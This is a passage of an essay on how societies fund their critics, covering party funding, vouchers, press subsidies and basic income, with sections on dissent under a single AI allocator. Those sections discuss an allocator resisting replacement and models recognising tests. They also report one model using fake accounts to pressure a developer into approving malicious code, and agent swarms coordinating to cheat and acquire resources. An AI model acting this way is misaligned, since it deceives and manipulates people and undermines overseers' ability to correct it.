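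Germany's rule denies money to dissenters who work to abolish democracy, but wanting a different economic system is not in itself grounds for exclusion. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the socialist party Die Linke, receives federal money as other party-affiliated foundations do. But which opponents a country will fund depends on its constitution, and if a socialist constitution listed public ownership among its basic principles, a similar clause could exclude Friedman's campaigner for capitalism.

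Britain has given public money to some politicians who reject its constitution. The House of Commons helps opposition parties with their parliamentary work through "Short Money", which is based on seats and votes and named after the minister who introduced it in 1975. Members of Sinn Féin, which wants Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom, refuse to swear allegiance to the monarch and so cannot take their seats. Since 2005, Parliament has nonetheless paid for their work as representatives, with a main budget of £86,245 in 2006/07, the first full year (Parallel Parliament's *Representative Money*). In March 2005, shortly before this funding began, the Commons had voted to suspend the Sinn Féin members' allowances for a year because of crimes it linked to the IRA. No court was involved, so Sinn Féin's funding depended on the votes of its opponents.

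The European Union is now testing its own exclusion rule. In July 2026, the European Parliament moved to start a review of Europe of Sovereign Nations, the European party to which the AfD belongs. A committee of independent experts has since found that the party violated the EU's founding values, so it may lose its registration and its EU funding (The Insider's *Euroskeptic "Europe of Sovereign Nations" party could lose EU funding* (2026)). Euronews' *Parteienfamilie der AfD droht der Verlust von 2 Mio EU-Fördergeldern* (2026) puts that funding at about €2 million. The party's group in the European Parliament would keep its status, according to Tageblatt's *EU-Parlament will Finanzierung rechter Parteienfamilie stoppen* (2026). Here too, rival parties started the process, but they had to make their case to independent experts.

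### Matching and vouchers

Matching funds and vouchers can help candidates before their first election, while payments based on votes received cannot. New York City pays candidates eight dollars for each dollar they raise in small donations from residents, so a $250 donation to a candidate for mayor brings in another $2,000. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, used this program in 2025 to defeat much better-known opponents. An appointed board can still refuse to pay candidates it suspects of breaking the rules, as it did in December 2024 with the sitting mayor, Eric Adams, who was under federal indictment.

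Matching favors supporters who have money to give, and Seattle's vouchers were meant to correct this. In 2015, voters there approved a property tax of $3 million a year to give every eligible resident four $25 vouchers, which they can assign to candidates in city elections. To qualify, candidates must collect signatures and small cash donations, at least 150 of each for a district council seat, and accept limits on fundraising and spending.

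Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) compared Seattle's elections before and after its voucher program began with those in other cities in Washington and California. They estimated that vouchers increased total contributions by 53 percent and the number of donors by 350 percent, entirely through people who gave less than $200. The number of candidates rose by 86 percent, and incumbents did worse. The estimates come from one city and two elections with vouchers, so the figures for candidates and incumbents are less certain than those for donors.

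Through 2023, fewer than one in ten residents used their vouchers in any election. The sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resembled the city's voters more closely than cash donors did, but were still older, whiter and better off than residents as a whole. Vouchers also did not keep large donors out. In 2019, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a group that campaigned in the council elections, though most of the candidates it supported lost.

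In August 2025, Seattle voters renewed the program for another ten years and raised the tax to $4.5 million a year. That November, Katie Wilson, a community organizer and socialist who had relied heavily on vouchers, narrowly defeated the sitting mayor.

Vouchers come closest of the four rules to solving Friedman's problem, because officials don't decide which of the government's critics get money and critics don't need rich backers. But Seattle publishes the names of people who assign vouchers and the candidates they choose. That is safe enough in a city where the mayor has little power over most people's jobs. In Venezuela, where officials punished people who had signed a petition, they could have used a public list of voucher users in the same way. A secret system would protect donors better but would make it harder to detect people who buy or forge vouchers.

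### Nordic newspapers

Governments can also subsidize critical newspapers without choosing them for their opinions. Norway began to do so in 1969 and Sweden in 1971, when many towns were losing their second newspaper. Advertisers preferred the larger of two local papers, so the smaller one had less money for reporting and lost even more readers. The subsidies went mainly to these weaker papers, under rules based on circulation and local market share.

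The governments acted partly out of self-interest. In Sweden, many of the struggling papers supported the governing Social Democrats. But the rules applied equally to other papers in the same position, so *Svenska Dagbladet*, a conservative Stockholm daily, received large subsidies for decades while it criticized Social Democratic governments. One of the largest recipients in Norway is *Klassekampen* ("The Class Struggle"), a daily that Maoists founded in 1969.

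The subsidies do not seem to have made newspapers timid. Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini pointed out in *Comparing Media Systems* (2004) that Nordic journalists became more critical of those in power while the subsidies were growing. Journalists in many countries without subsidies also became more critical then, so the subsidies probably did not cause the change, but they evidently did not prevent it.

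The subsidies saved some papers but not others. *Arbetet*, a Social Democratic daily in Malmö, closed in 2000 despite years of support. In many Swedish towns, the larger paper eventually bought the smaller one, so readers still had two titles but only one owner. If dissent depends on a plurality of sources, the subsidies partly failed to protect it.

In 2024, Sweden began to replace its formula-based press subsidies with a system that relies more on judgment. A public council assesses applicants, and local news in places with little coverage gets priority. Small national papers with strong political views complained that they would lose much of their income. The change may well be good for local journalism, but a radical paper that loses money would find the council's judgment of quality or need much harder to challenge than a formula, because anyone can check a formula's arithmetic.

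### Buying good coverage in Hungary

A government that buys advertising can reward newspapers without a subsidy program. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs, 2021) studies this in Hungary, using data on advertising and on newspapers' coverage of corruption scandals. A newspaper friendly to the government might attract more state advertising because it reaches more of the readers the advertiser wants. To rule this out, Szeidl and Szucs compared state advertising with private companies' advertising in the same media, and looked at what happened when an outlet's owner or its relationship with the government suddenly changed.

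The clearest case was that of Lajos Simicska, a businessman and close ally of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán who owned the newspaper *Magyar Nemzet*. The two men quarreled publicly in February 2015. State advertising then moved away from Simicska's companies, and his newspaper began to cover government corruption much more. Its readers had not changed overnight, so reader demand cannot explain the change in coverage. Szeidl and Szucs found that, among the outlets they studied, those with ties to the government received far more state advertising and reported less on government scandals.

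Orbán's break with Simicska does not by itself show that state advertising had kept Simicska's outlets from criticizing the government, since an angry owner might have ordered the new coverage anyway. Szeidl and Szucs argue that the two sides were exchanging favors, but this conclusion depends on the assumptions of their economic model. The advertising favors are well established. *Magyar Nemzet* kept criticizing the government for three years with Simicska's money, and closed in April 2018, days after Orbán won another election.

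Hungarians could also direct 1 percent of their income tax to an organization of their choice, much like a voucher, and independent news sites were among those that benefited. Such a scheme protects critics only as long as the government cannot exclude them from it. In May 2025, a member of Orbán's party proposed a law that would have let the government list organizations it said threatened the country's sovereignty and bar them from receiving this money. Parliament postponed the vote after large protests.

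### The end of federal money for American public broadcasting

The United States had tried to protect public broadcasting from this kind of pressure. Congress paid the money to a private nonprofit, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed most of it on to local radio and television stations. A 1967 law barred federal officials from controlling what the stations broadcast. Since the 1970s, Congress had also approved the money two years in advance, so that a politician angry about a program could not immediately cut the budget.

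These safeguards worked for about half a century. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding the national networks NPR and PBS, which he called biased. In July, Congress narrowly voted to take back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation began to close within days, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

Supporters of the cut argued that taxpayers should not have to pay for journalism they consider hostile to them. This objection applies to every scheme described here, including a formula that funds parties most voters despise. A legislature is entitled to stop funding the media altogether, but the president had given the networks' coverage as his reason for the cut, so other broadcasters could see that criticism might cost them their funding.

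How much a broadcaster suffered depended on its other income. NPR got only about 1 percent of its revenue directly from the federal government, though it also relied on fees from local stations that received federal money. PBS got about 15 percent. Both stayed on the air, and donations from listeners and viewers rose. But some rural stations had depended on federal money for more than half their budgets and had few rich listeners. Foundations offered about $37 million in emergency support, or roughly 7 percent of what the corporation had been receiving each year.

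Grants that expire are even easier to end. In March 2026, the German minister Karin Prien announced that she would let all current grants from a €191 million program for democracy projects run out by the end of the year and then redesign the program. *Auf Linie bringen* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2026), an article in a left-wing newspaper, reported that recipients called this an attack on organizations she disliked. Whatever her motives, she did not have to accuse any recipient of wrongdoing, and none had a right to another grant.

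### What makes a government keep paying its opponents

A funding formula makes favoritism visible, and a court can sometimes correct it, but neither safeguard helps if the majority can repeal the formula. British governments have mostly preserved Short Money, the public funding for opposition parties in the House of Commons, because they expect to need it themselves. In 2015, the Conservative government planned to cut it by 19 percent but largely gave up the plan after other parties objected. A ruling party that never expected to lose would have had less reason to back down. The Conservatives lost power in 2024 and began to receive the money.

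Rival parties also enforce the rules. It took 216 members of the Bundestag to bring the case against the higher cap, and the AfD had the money and lawyers to sue over funding for its foundation. A new movement with fifty members formally has the same constitutional rights but can rarely afford years of litigation.

Several schemes also require private donations. New York pays nothing to a candidate without donors, and Seattle's candidates have to collect cash before they can use vouchers. A German party that raised no money of its own would get nothing from the state, however many votes it won, because the Constitutional Court wants parties to depend on citizens rather than on the government. But the donors can be state employees. Polish workers who paid Solidarity dues out of their state wages would have met the German rule, as long as they were free to spend those wages as they liked.

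Public money can help opposition parties a great deal, as it did for the Mexican opposition that won in 2000. The government no longer controlled the election authority that distributed the money. But the opposition parties were also old and had experienced politicians, and most of their voters did not work for the state.

No country has tried to fund its opposition in an economy with no private employers or donors, so nobody knows whether these schemes could work there. Independent courts and rivals with a real chance of winning seem to do more than large private fortunes to keep the payments going. Private money matters most when a movement is too new to qualify for public funds or when the government stops paying.

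## Dissent under a single AI allocator

The schemes that now pay opposition parties survive because courts, rival parties and private donors can defend them. In an economy with an AI allocator, judges, parties and donors would all get their own resources from the system they might have to restrain. Suppose 200 people in that economy want to replace the allocator with markets, elected planners or different software. They would have to ask the allocator for food while they campaign, server capacity for a website, a hall for meetings and help from a lawyer.

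Friedman's campaigner had to persuade several state agencies. A dissident group under a single AI allocator has to persuade only the allocator, so it is better off than the campaigner if the allocator is tolerant and much worse off if it is not. Underground publishers in Poland could pay a state printer to do the work and keep quiet, but an automated printing works would have no employee to pay.

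### Whom the group would be opposing

If a government runs the allocator, a dissenting group is opposing the officials who choose the allocator's goals. This is close to Friedman's case, with software in place of the mill managers, and the group can still hope to win elections if the country holds them. But the officials would need fewer helpers to punish critics. In Venezuela, the Maisanta program had to spread from office to office, whereas a single instruction to an allocator would take effect everywhere.

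If a company runs the allocator, a dissenting group opposes the company's owners and executives, and a government might take the group's side. That would help only while the government had courts and inspectors who did not depend on the company. In Carvalho's worst case, AI companies can harm firms they dislike by denying them access to critical applications, and also become part of the security state. It would then be hard to distinguish an allocator run by a company from one run by the government.

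*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told a critic that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". Amodei added that the public benefits when some people have the job of scrutinizing AI companies. If an AI company ran the allocator, all of those people would live on what the company gave them.

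If no human runs the allocator, dissenters have nobody to vote out or take to court. They would have to persuade their fellow citizens to shut the system down, and the system would have to let them. AI researchers call this willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical in a system far more capable than people, because the system would have to accept limits it could overcome.

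People may not know whether the AI allocator they live under is neutral or just carries out its creators' decisions. Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, provided the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A government or company could pass off its own decisions as the output of a neutral system, and its critics would then waste their effort on the software.

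### Four ways to answer the request

The allocator could refuse resources to a group campaigning to replace it. A system whose task is to feed everyone might do this without malice, if it calculated that the campaign endangered the food supply. It might also give the group food but no hall or servers. The members would then have a livelihood and could still talk to their neighbors, but they would have no campaign funds.

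A more generous allocator could judge each request on its merits, but it would then be judging proposals to abolish itself. If it agreed with a group's proposal, it could hand over power without a campaign, so the groups that most need its support are the ones it thinks are wrong. It could try to reward careful argument whatever the conclusion, but applicants would soon learn what it considers careful and write to please it. An allocator that judges on merit also has no reason to support a case it considers nonsense, whereas a publisher might print one in the hope of selling books.

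Sharing resources by number of supporters would avoid this judgment. But if a city of a million people shared 5,000 evenings of hall time a year this way, a group of 200 would get one evening. New movements would face the same obstacle as new parties in countries that fund parties according to their votes. The allocator would also need to count supporters, which would give it a list of its opponents unless it could count them without learning their names.

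Finally, the allocator could give everyone the same budget without asking how they spend it. Suppose each person gets 1,000 credits a month and needs 800 for food and housing. If the 200 members each give 50 credits, they have 10,000, enough to hire a hall for four evenings at 500 each, spend 3,000 on servers and pay a lawyer 5,000. The first two members would have only 100 credits between them and could not turn to a rich patron, but they could afford to send messages.

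This policy works only if people can also pool their credits and pay one another. Otherwise, the group could not hire its lawyer. Prices must also rise when something is scarce. If halls were cheap and always full, the allocator would have to choose among the applicants again. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* recounts a related system that the economist Oskar Lange proposed for a socialist economy. A planning board would set prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared.

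By this point, the allocator makes far fewer of the decisions. People have something like a market, in which they decide what to buy, sell services to each other and pay for causes that the allocator might consider mistaken. Friedman could treat this as support for his thesis, though a market socialist could reply that no private person owns the hall or the servers. Either way, dissenters are safer because the allocator has given up discretion that they would otherwise have to trust it to use well.

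The equal budget has weaknesses too. The allocator would still have to question some purchases, such as explosives, and whoever wrote the list of exceptions could lengthen it. A single owner of every hall could also double the price for everyone in the month before a vote on its own future. The increase would hurt the opposition most, even though it applied to everyone, because people who are content with the allocation have less need to meet.

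### The case for a tolerant allocator

Unlike the senior officials in Friedman's argument, an AI allocator has no salary, party or career to lose. Its designers could reserve a share of all halls and servers for groups that want to replace the allocator, and a group's request would not depend on an official who might be too afraid to answer it. Sparks and Jayaram add that software does not get hungry, moody or proud, and that it can apply a rule without the discretion human officials have.

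Pettit's theory of freedom seems the least favorable to powerful providers, yet he once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described. Luck (2024) quotes this remark in *Freedom, AI and God* as a sign that Pettit may have considered such beings promising guardians of a free state.

Inspectors could also test an AI allocator in ways they can't test officials. With a copy of the software, they could submit 10,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the applicant's politics and compare the answers. Researchers who sent requests for help to Chinese county governments could hardly have sent the same official thousands of versions of one letter.

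Some people who work on AI already think well of its values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, compares what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want. evhub considers the choice close and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future systems.

The claim about careers is weaker than it looks. Rost cites a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies for most goals tend to gain and keep power. An allocator whose goal is to feed everyone can pursue it only while it is in charge, so it could resist replacement without any personal ambition, unless its designers had managed to prevent this.

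### Suspicion, records and permission

Even a perfectly tolerant allocator would have to convince people that it was tolerant. Someone who thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that it secretly penalized critics would risk everything they live on by speaking out, rather than one job as in a country with many employers. A suspicion they might otherwise ignore could therefore keep them quiet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, expects people to pander to a superintelligent AI and plan their lives around its possible reactions, even if it is friendly. If they did, an allocator that measured its popularity by counting complaints would overestimate it.

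The allocator would also have a record of every transaction. Polish readers could pay for banned books in cash, but an allocator that delivers the paper, books the hall and runs the servers can identify who used them. It might never use the records against anyone, but they would remain if a less tolerant government or company took it over. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to issue digital money that the issuer can verify but cannot trace. This would help keep payments private, but the allocator could still record who attended a meeting in a hall it manages.

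Sparrow's main objection would apply even if nobody were afraid. Drawing on Pettit, Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to citizens' arguments, and citizens must be able to stop rulers who fail to persuade them, by overthrowing them as a last resort. People could not overthrow a superintelligent AI, even if it listened very well, so like the kind master, it would leave them free only for as long as it chose to.

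Luck replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that a perfectly good God does not exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also questions Sparrow's doubt that an AI with unchangeable good motives could be a real agent, since most people are agents even though they cannot form a genuine wish to torture a child for fun.

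Luck is right that a fixed motive does not rule out agency, but the comparison with God leaves out the engineers. On the account Luck uses, God's goodness follows from what God is, and nobody can retrain God. An allocator's tolerance would come from a design that might contain mistakes and that somebody might be able to change. If the design made it impossible for the allocator to cut off its critics, whoever could alter the design would hold the power that worries Sparrow. If nobody could alter it, people would also be stuck with any mistakes in it.

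### Can anyone verify an AI's goodwill today?

Inspecting an allocator's rules would be most useful if the rules were short. Anyone can check the formula for funding German parties, but a modern AI system's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is *opaque*, because people lack the tools or permission to examine it, from reasoning that is *incomprehensible* even with full access. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure could remove that kind of opacity, but it would not help people follow incomprehensible reasoning.

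Current evidence about AI motives comes mainly from tests of whether models are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

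In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reason would not apply to an AI allocator, because a system able to run an economy would be far more capable. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

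METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help other developers. A sole allocator could not give this reason because it would have no competitors, though it might cite security. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

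Good behavior in a test is also hard to interpret. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests.

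Fair treatment of critics is a narrower question than catastrophic risk, and inspectors could answer part of it by sending the allocator paired requests from critics and non-critics. But an allocator would be unusually good at spotting a test. Because it supplies everyone's food and housing, its records would show that an invented group had no real members. Inspectors could get around this by testing an isolated copy with invented records, if they could make those records convincing. They would also need an income that the allocator could not stop, just as Anthropic cannot now stop the income of METR's staff.

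### A simulated planner with a perfect record

Someone might accept these dangers in exchange for an economy that works much better, and the June 2026 simulation in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* seems to support that trade-off. It compares a planner with two kinds of market, using a weighted average of eleven types of loss, including unmet demand, corruption and rights violations. Over ten simulated worlds, the mean loss was 0.102 for the planner, 0.307 for the ordinary market and 0.268 for a market with stronger hedging and smoother prices. In a simulated fuel shock, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, while the ordinary market left 78 percent unmet.

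But the benchmark has built-in advantages for the planner, including a count of rights violations that is fixed at zero. The simulation includes an adversary that searches for conditions in which the planner does badly, with heavy weight on rights violations. The adversary could never find a violation because the code did not allow any.

The planner might still outperform both markets if it were penalized for silencing critics. Suppose rights had a weight of 0.12, roughly the minimum the program aims for, and a planner that silenced every critic scored 1 for violations. Its mean loss would rise from 0.102 to 0.222, which is still lower than either market's. Averaging lets a planner offset censorship by delivering enough food and fuel. To protect dissent, a designer would have to prohibit the planner from censoring critics, however well it performed elsewhere.

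### Would several AI systems be safer?

Several proposals would avoid a single allocator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat advanced AI systems as a fourth power beside people, the state and enterprises, and propose a federal arrangement in which all four check one another. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might reduce domination, but leaves the idea for separate study.

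Dividing power by function, as constitutions often do, would protect dissenters much less than having several AI systems whose work overlaps. Suppose each request has a 20 percent chance of refusal, independent of the others. If one system controls food, another servers, a third halls and a fourth legal help, a dissenting group needs all four to agree, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If each system can supply all four goods, the group goes without a particular good only if all four systems refuse it, which has a chance of 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The chance of getting all four goods is then over 99 percent.

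By the same calculation, if the four general providers run copies of one model that always give the same answer, asking a second one doesn't help, and the chance falls back to 41 percent. In practice, copies can differ somewhat, because their answers involve randomness and their owners can give them different instructions. But they share whatever biases their training produced, and one update from the developer could change them all. They might also cooperate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, describe swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

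A useful test of whether AI providers are independent is whether any single person, company or update could make all of them refuse a dissenting group. Using different models is not enough if one ministry can instruct them all, and cooperatives that run the same model may still be fairly independent if each sets its own rules. Providers that share infrastructure can fail the test, as WikiLeaks found when thousands of banks relied on the same two card networks. Each AI system would also need its own halls and servers to offer, because a second AI that could only criticize the first one's refusal would leave the group without a place to meet.

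Truly separate providers would give the group much of the protection that Friedman attributed to competing firms, even if every provider were publicly owned. They would not restore the leverage that citizens lose when nobody needs their work. They might also be hard to create once one allocator was in charge, because a group campaigning for them would have to ask that allocator for a place to meet. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their proposal relies on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up sharply.

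## Entitlements that the allocator cannot withdraw

An allocator that gave everyone an equal budget could change its policy the next day. People who depended on it might be safer if each held a share of its output that it could not take back. An *entitlement* is a claim to resources that a person holds by right, such as a monthly income. It is *unconditional* if nothing the person does can forfeit it, and *irrevocable* if the provider cannot cancel it. An income with both features would count as an independent resource even if its recipients were campaigning against the authority that paid it.

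### Income as the power to say no

Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that freedom requires means as well as rights. He proposed paying everyone the highest basic income the economy could sustain, including people who choose not to work. Pettit supported a basic income because it would help protect people from domination, and argued in a 2007 article that a society could entrench it much as it entrenches constitutional rights.

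*Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (Widerquist 2013) describes freedom as the power to say no. It opens with a student who drives home to Nevada and finds that casinos own the whole state. The student can turn down any particular casino, but nobody can eat or sleep in Nevada without serving one of the owners, and each owner denies responsibility for the overall situation. Widerquist concludes that a choice of masters does not make the student free, but that a basic income would help. As with Macpherson's objection to Friedman, the point matters most for people who campaign against the owners themselves.

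But a basic income lets people say no to employers, though not to whoever pays it. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) notes that some republicans favor a basic income because they see administrative bureaucracies as a possible threat to non-domination. If everybody gets the same payment, officials have no cases to judge and lose the kind of power that Chinese neighborhood officials had over people on Dibao, although somebody still has to send the money.

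### Friedman's negative income tax

Friedman himself proposed a guaranteed income, which he called a negative income tax. The government would pay people who earned less than a set threshold part of the difference. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50 percent, a person with no earnings would get $10,000, and a person who earned $8,000 would get $6,000 in addition to those earnings.

The philosopher Joshua Preiss argues that Friedman's premises should have made this proposal his highest priority. Friedman's questions about paper and halls imply that political freedom requires resources as well as a legal right to speak. In Preiss's view, a large enough negative income tax would also meet Macpherson's objection that exchange is not voluntary for workers who must take some job. It would also give poor people some means of answering the rich, who can use money to influence the laws.

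Preiss therefore thinks Friedman's followers should not dismantle the rest of the welfare state until this income is in place, preferably in the constitution. The income would have to be enough for people to stop working altogether, rise with the cost of living, and be higher in countries where money buys more political influence.

Friedman was less committed to the negative income tax, which he valued mainly as a simpler and less intrusive way to relieve poverty. He wrote in 1968 that he did not know whether he would favor it in a world without government welfare. Preiss is convincing about voluntary exchange, because a person with an income can refuse every job. The argument about dissent is harder to make, because a person who lived on a negative income tax could defy every employer but not the tax office, which would have to check their earnings. The payment gives wage earners a second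 source of income, but it would be their only source if wages disappeared.

### What the entitlement would need

An income that keeps people alive does not necessarily let them campaign. An entitlement would have to meet five conditions to replace independent property, and governments have failed to meet each of them.

| Property | What can happen without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The provider rewards good behavior | Alaska withholds a year's dividend from residents sentenced for a felony |
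| Irrevocable | An official or a majority cancels it | Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 |
| Large enough to leave a surplus | People can eat but not campaign | Inflation consumed most of Iran's cash transfer |
| Usable for politics without permission | The money buys only what the provider approves | Iran's food credit of 2026 |
| Free to be pooled | Many people have a little and no group has enough | Russia prosecuted people who sent small sums to Navalny's foundation |

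A government that made unauthorized marches a felony could use a rule like Alaska's rule about felonies to stop marchers' income. Since September 2026, people whose convictions a court has thrown out can ask Alaska to review the dividends they missed, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). But a protester who won an appeal would still have had to live without the money until then.

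Iran's food credit is worth 10 million rials, or about $6, per person. Recipients can spend it on chicken, eggs, rice and other listed foods, of any brand and in any quantity (bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026)). They cannot use it to rent a hall, but it can still help a dissident who has other income, because the cash they would have spent on rice can now pay for leaflets. If an allocator supplied everything in kind, people would have no cash to redirect in this way.

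The recipient must also be able to use an irrevocable payment. A government that cannot repeal the payment may still be able to freeze the bank account it arrives in, as Canada froze protesters' accounts in 2022.

### Ten thousand small donors

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, each entitled to $15,000 a year, and one in 1,000 supports some cause. If each of the 10,000 supporters gives $500 a year, the cause has $5 million a year. It could employ 30 people at $80,000 each and have $2.6 million left for halls, publications and lawyers. None of the supporters needs to be rich, and no official has to approve the cause.

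Friedman would have asked how the cause found 10,000 supporters before it had any money. Its first ten supporters have only $5,000 between them, enough for a website and some leaflets. At 200 supporters it has $100,000 and can hire an organizer. The entitlement makes the start-up problem much smaller, because even converts with no other money to spare bring some, but it does not remove the problem. A patron like Engels can pay for years of work on an idea that almost nobody yet believes, which pooled entitlements cannot do.

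The $500 a person has left after buying necessities is also much less secure than the $15,000 entitlement. If necessities cost $14,500, a 4 percent price rise brings them to $15,080. Everyone can still buy nearly as much food and housing as before, but supporters have nothing left to give, and a campaign that raised $5 million a year from them loses its whole budget. An allocator that set prices could do this without reducing anybody's entitlement.

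### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment puts at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and politicians cannot spend the principal without amending the constitution again. For over thirty years, the dividend followed a formula in an ordinary law. The state took 21 percent of the fund's net income over the previous five years and divided half of that among eligible residents.

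In 2016, Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker, who faced a deficit, cut this to about $696 million, and each resident got $1,022, roughly half of what they had expected. A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court (*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, 2017). Alaska's constitution forbids laws that reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 exception covers money going into the fund but not the income the fund earns, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

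Legislators have set the amount every year since. It ranged from $992 to $1,606 between 2017 and 2021, according to the Peninsula Clarion, and rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high. *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that the 2025 payment of $1,000 was the lowest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. The constitution protected the fund very well but did little to protect residents' payments. The fund had grown to $86.3 billion by February 2026, according to *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026).

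Attempts to write the dividend into Alaska's constitution have not succeeded. In 2024, an amendment fell five votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the state House, the Peninsula Clarion reports. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed another in 2026 (Alaska Legislature, *SJR 23*).

Opponents of a large dividend have a strong argument that the money may be needed elsewhere. In April 2026, a House committee backed a dividend of about $3,800, which would have used up nearly half of Alaska's $3 billion reserve. Senator Bert Stedman replied that schools were "literally falling apart" and asked whether people wanted a school or a large check (KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026)). If the dividend had been irrevocable, the state would have had to pay it before funding the schools. Stronger constitutional protection for an income leaves a society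 less able to redirect the money when other needs arise.

The Alaskan cuts took as much from Walker's critics as from his supporters, so they did not punish dissent. A uniform cut is far less dangerous to an opposition than a power to stop particular people's payments, but it can still shrink what people have to spare. Fortune (2025) described a mother whose family expected three checks of $1,000, enough to cover a $2,600 bill and leave some money for her sons.

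### Iran's cash transfer

Iran's government cut the real value of a cash payment without passing a law, by keeping the amount fixed while prices rose. In December 2010, it sharply raised the prices of fuel, bread and utilities, and in compensation began paying 455,000 rials a month (about $45 at the time) for nearly every Iranian. For an average household, this came to two thirds of the minimum wage. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) reports that the payment had lost about 70 percent of its purchasing power by 2017 and about 90 percent by the end of 2018. The Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* (2018) estimates that the transfer reduced the poverty rate by 11.3 percentage points in 2011/12 but by only 6.4 points four years later.

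Taking the money away openly proved much harder. In 2016, Iran's parliament passed a law that would have excluded about 24 million people. The government removed only 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. In 2018, after unrest in about a hundred cities, it quietly dropped a plan to exclude millions more. People evidently resist losing a payment more fiercely than they resist its slow decline, perhaps because they can see when it stops and whom to blame. Sanctions and a collapsing currency caused much of the inflation, so the decline was not simply a plan to save money. However, the government chose not to raise the payment.

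Karshenas and Tabatabai think the transfer could fade away because nobody had presented it as a citizen's right from the start. But inflation would have eroded a right to a fixed number of rials just as fast. The right would have to be to a fixed amount of purchasing power, which requires someone to measure prices honestly. Argentina's government published inflation figures that were far too low for several years after 2007, which reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds. An allocator that set the prices and also compiled the statistics could raise prices and then understate the increase.

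The Iranian payment also did not give each person a separate income, which an entitlement must do to protect individuals. It went to heads of households, about 90 percent of whom were men, so a wife had no payment of her own to rely on if her husband disliked her politics.

### Holding the thing itself

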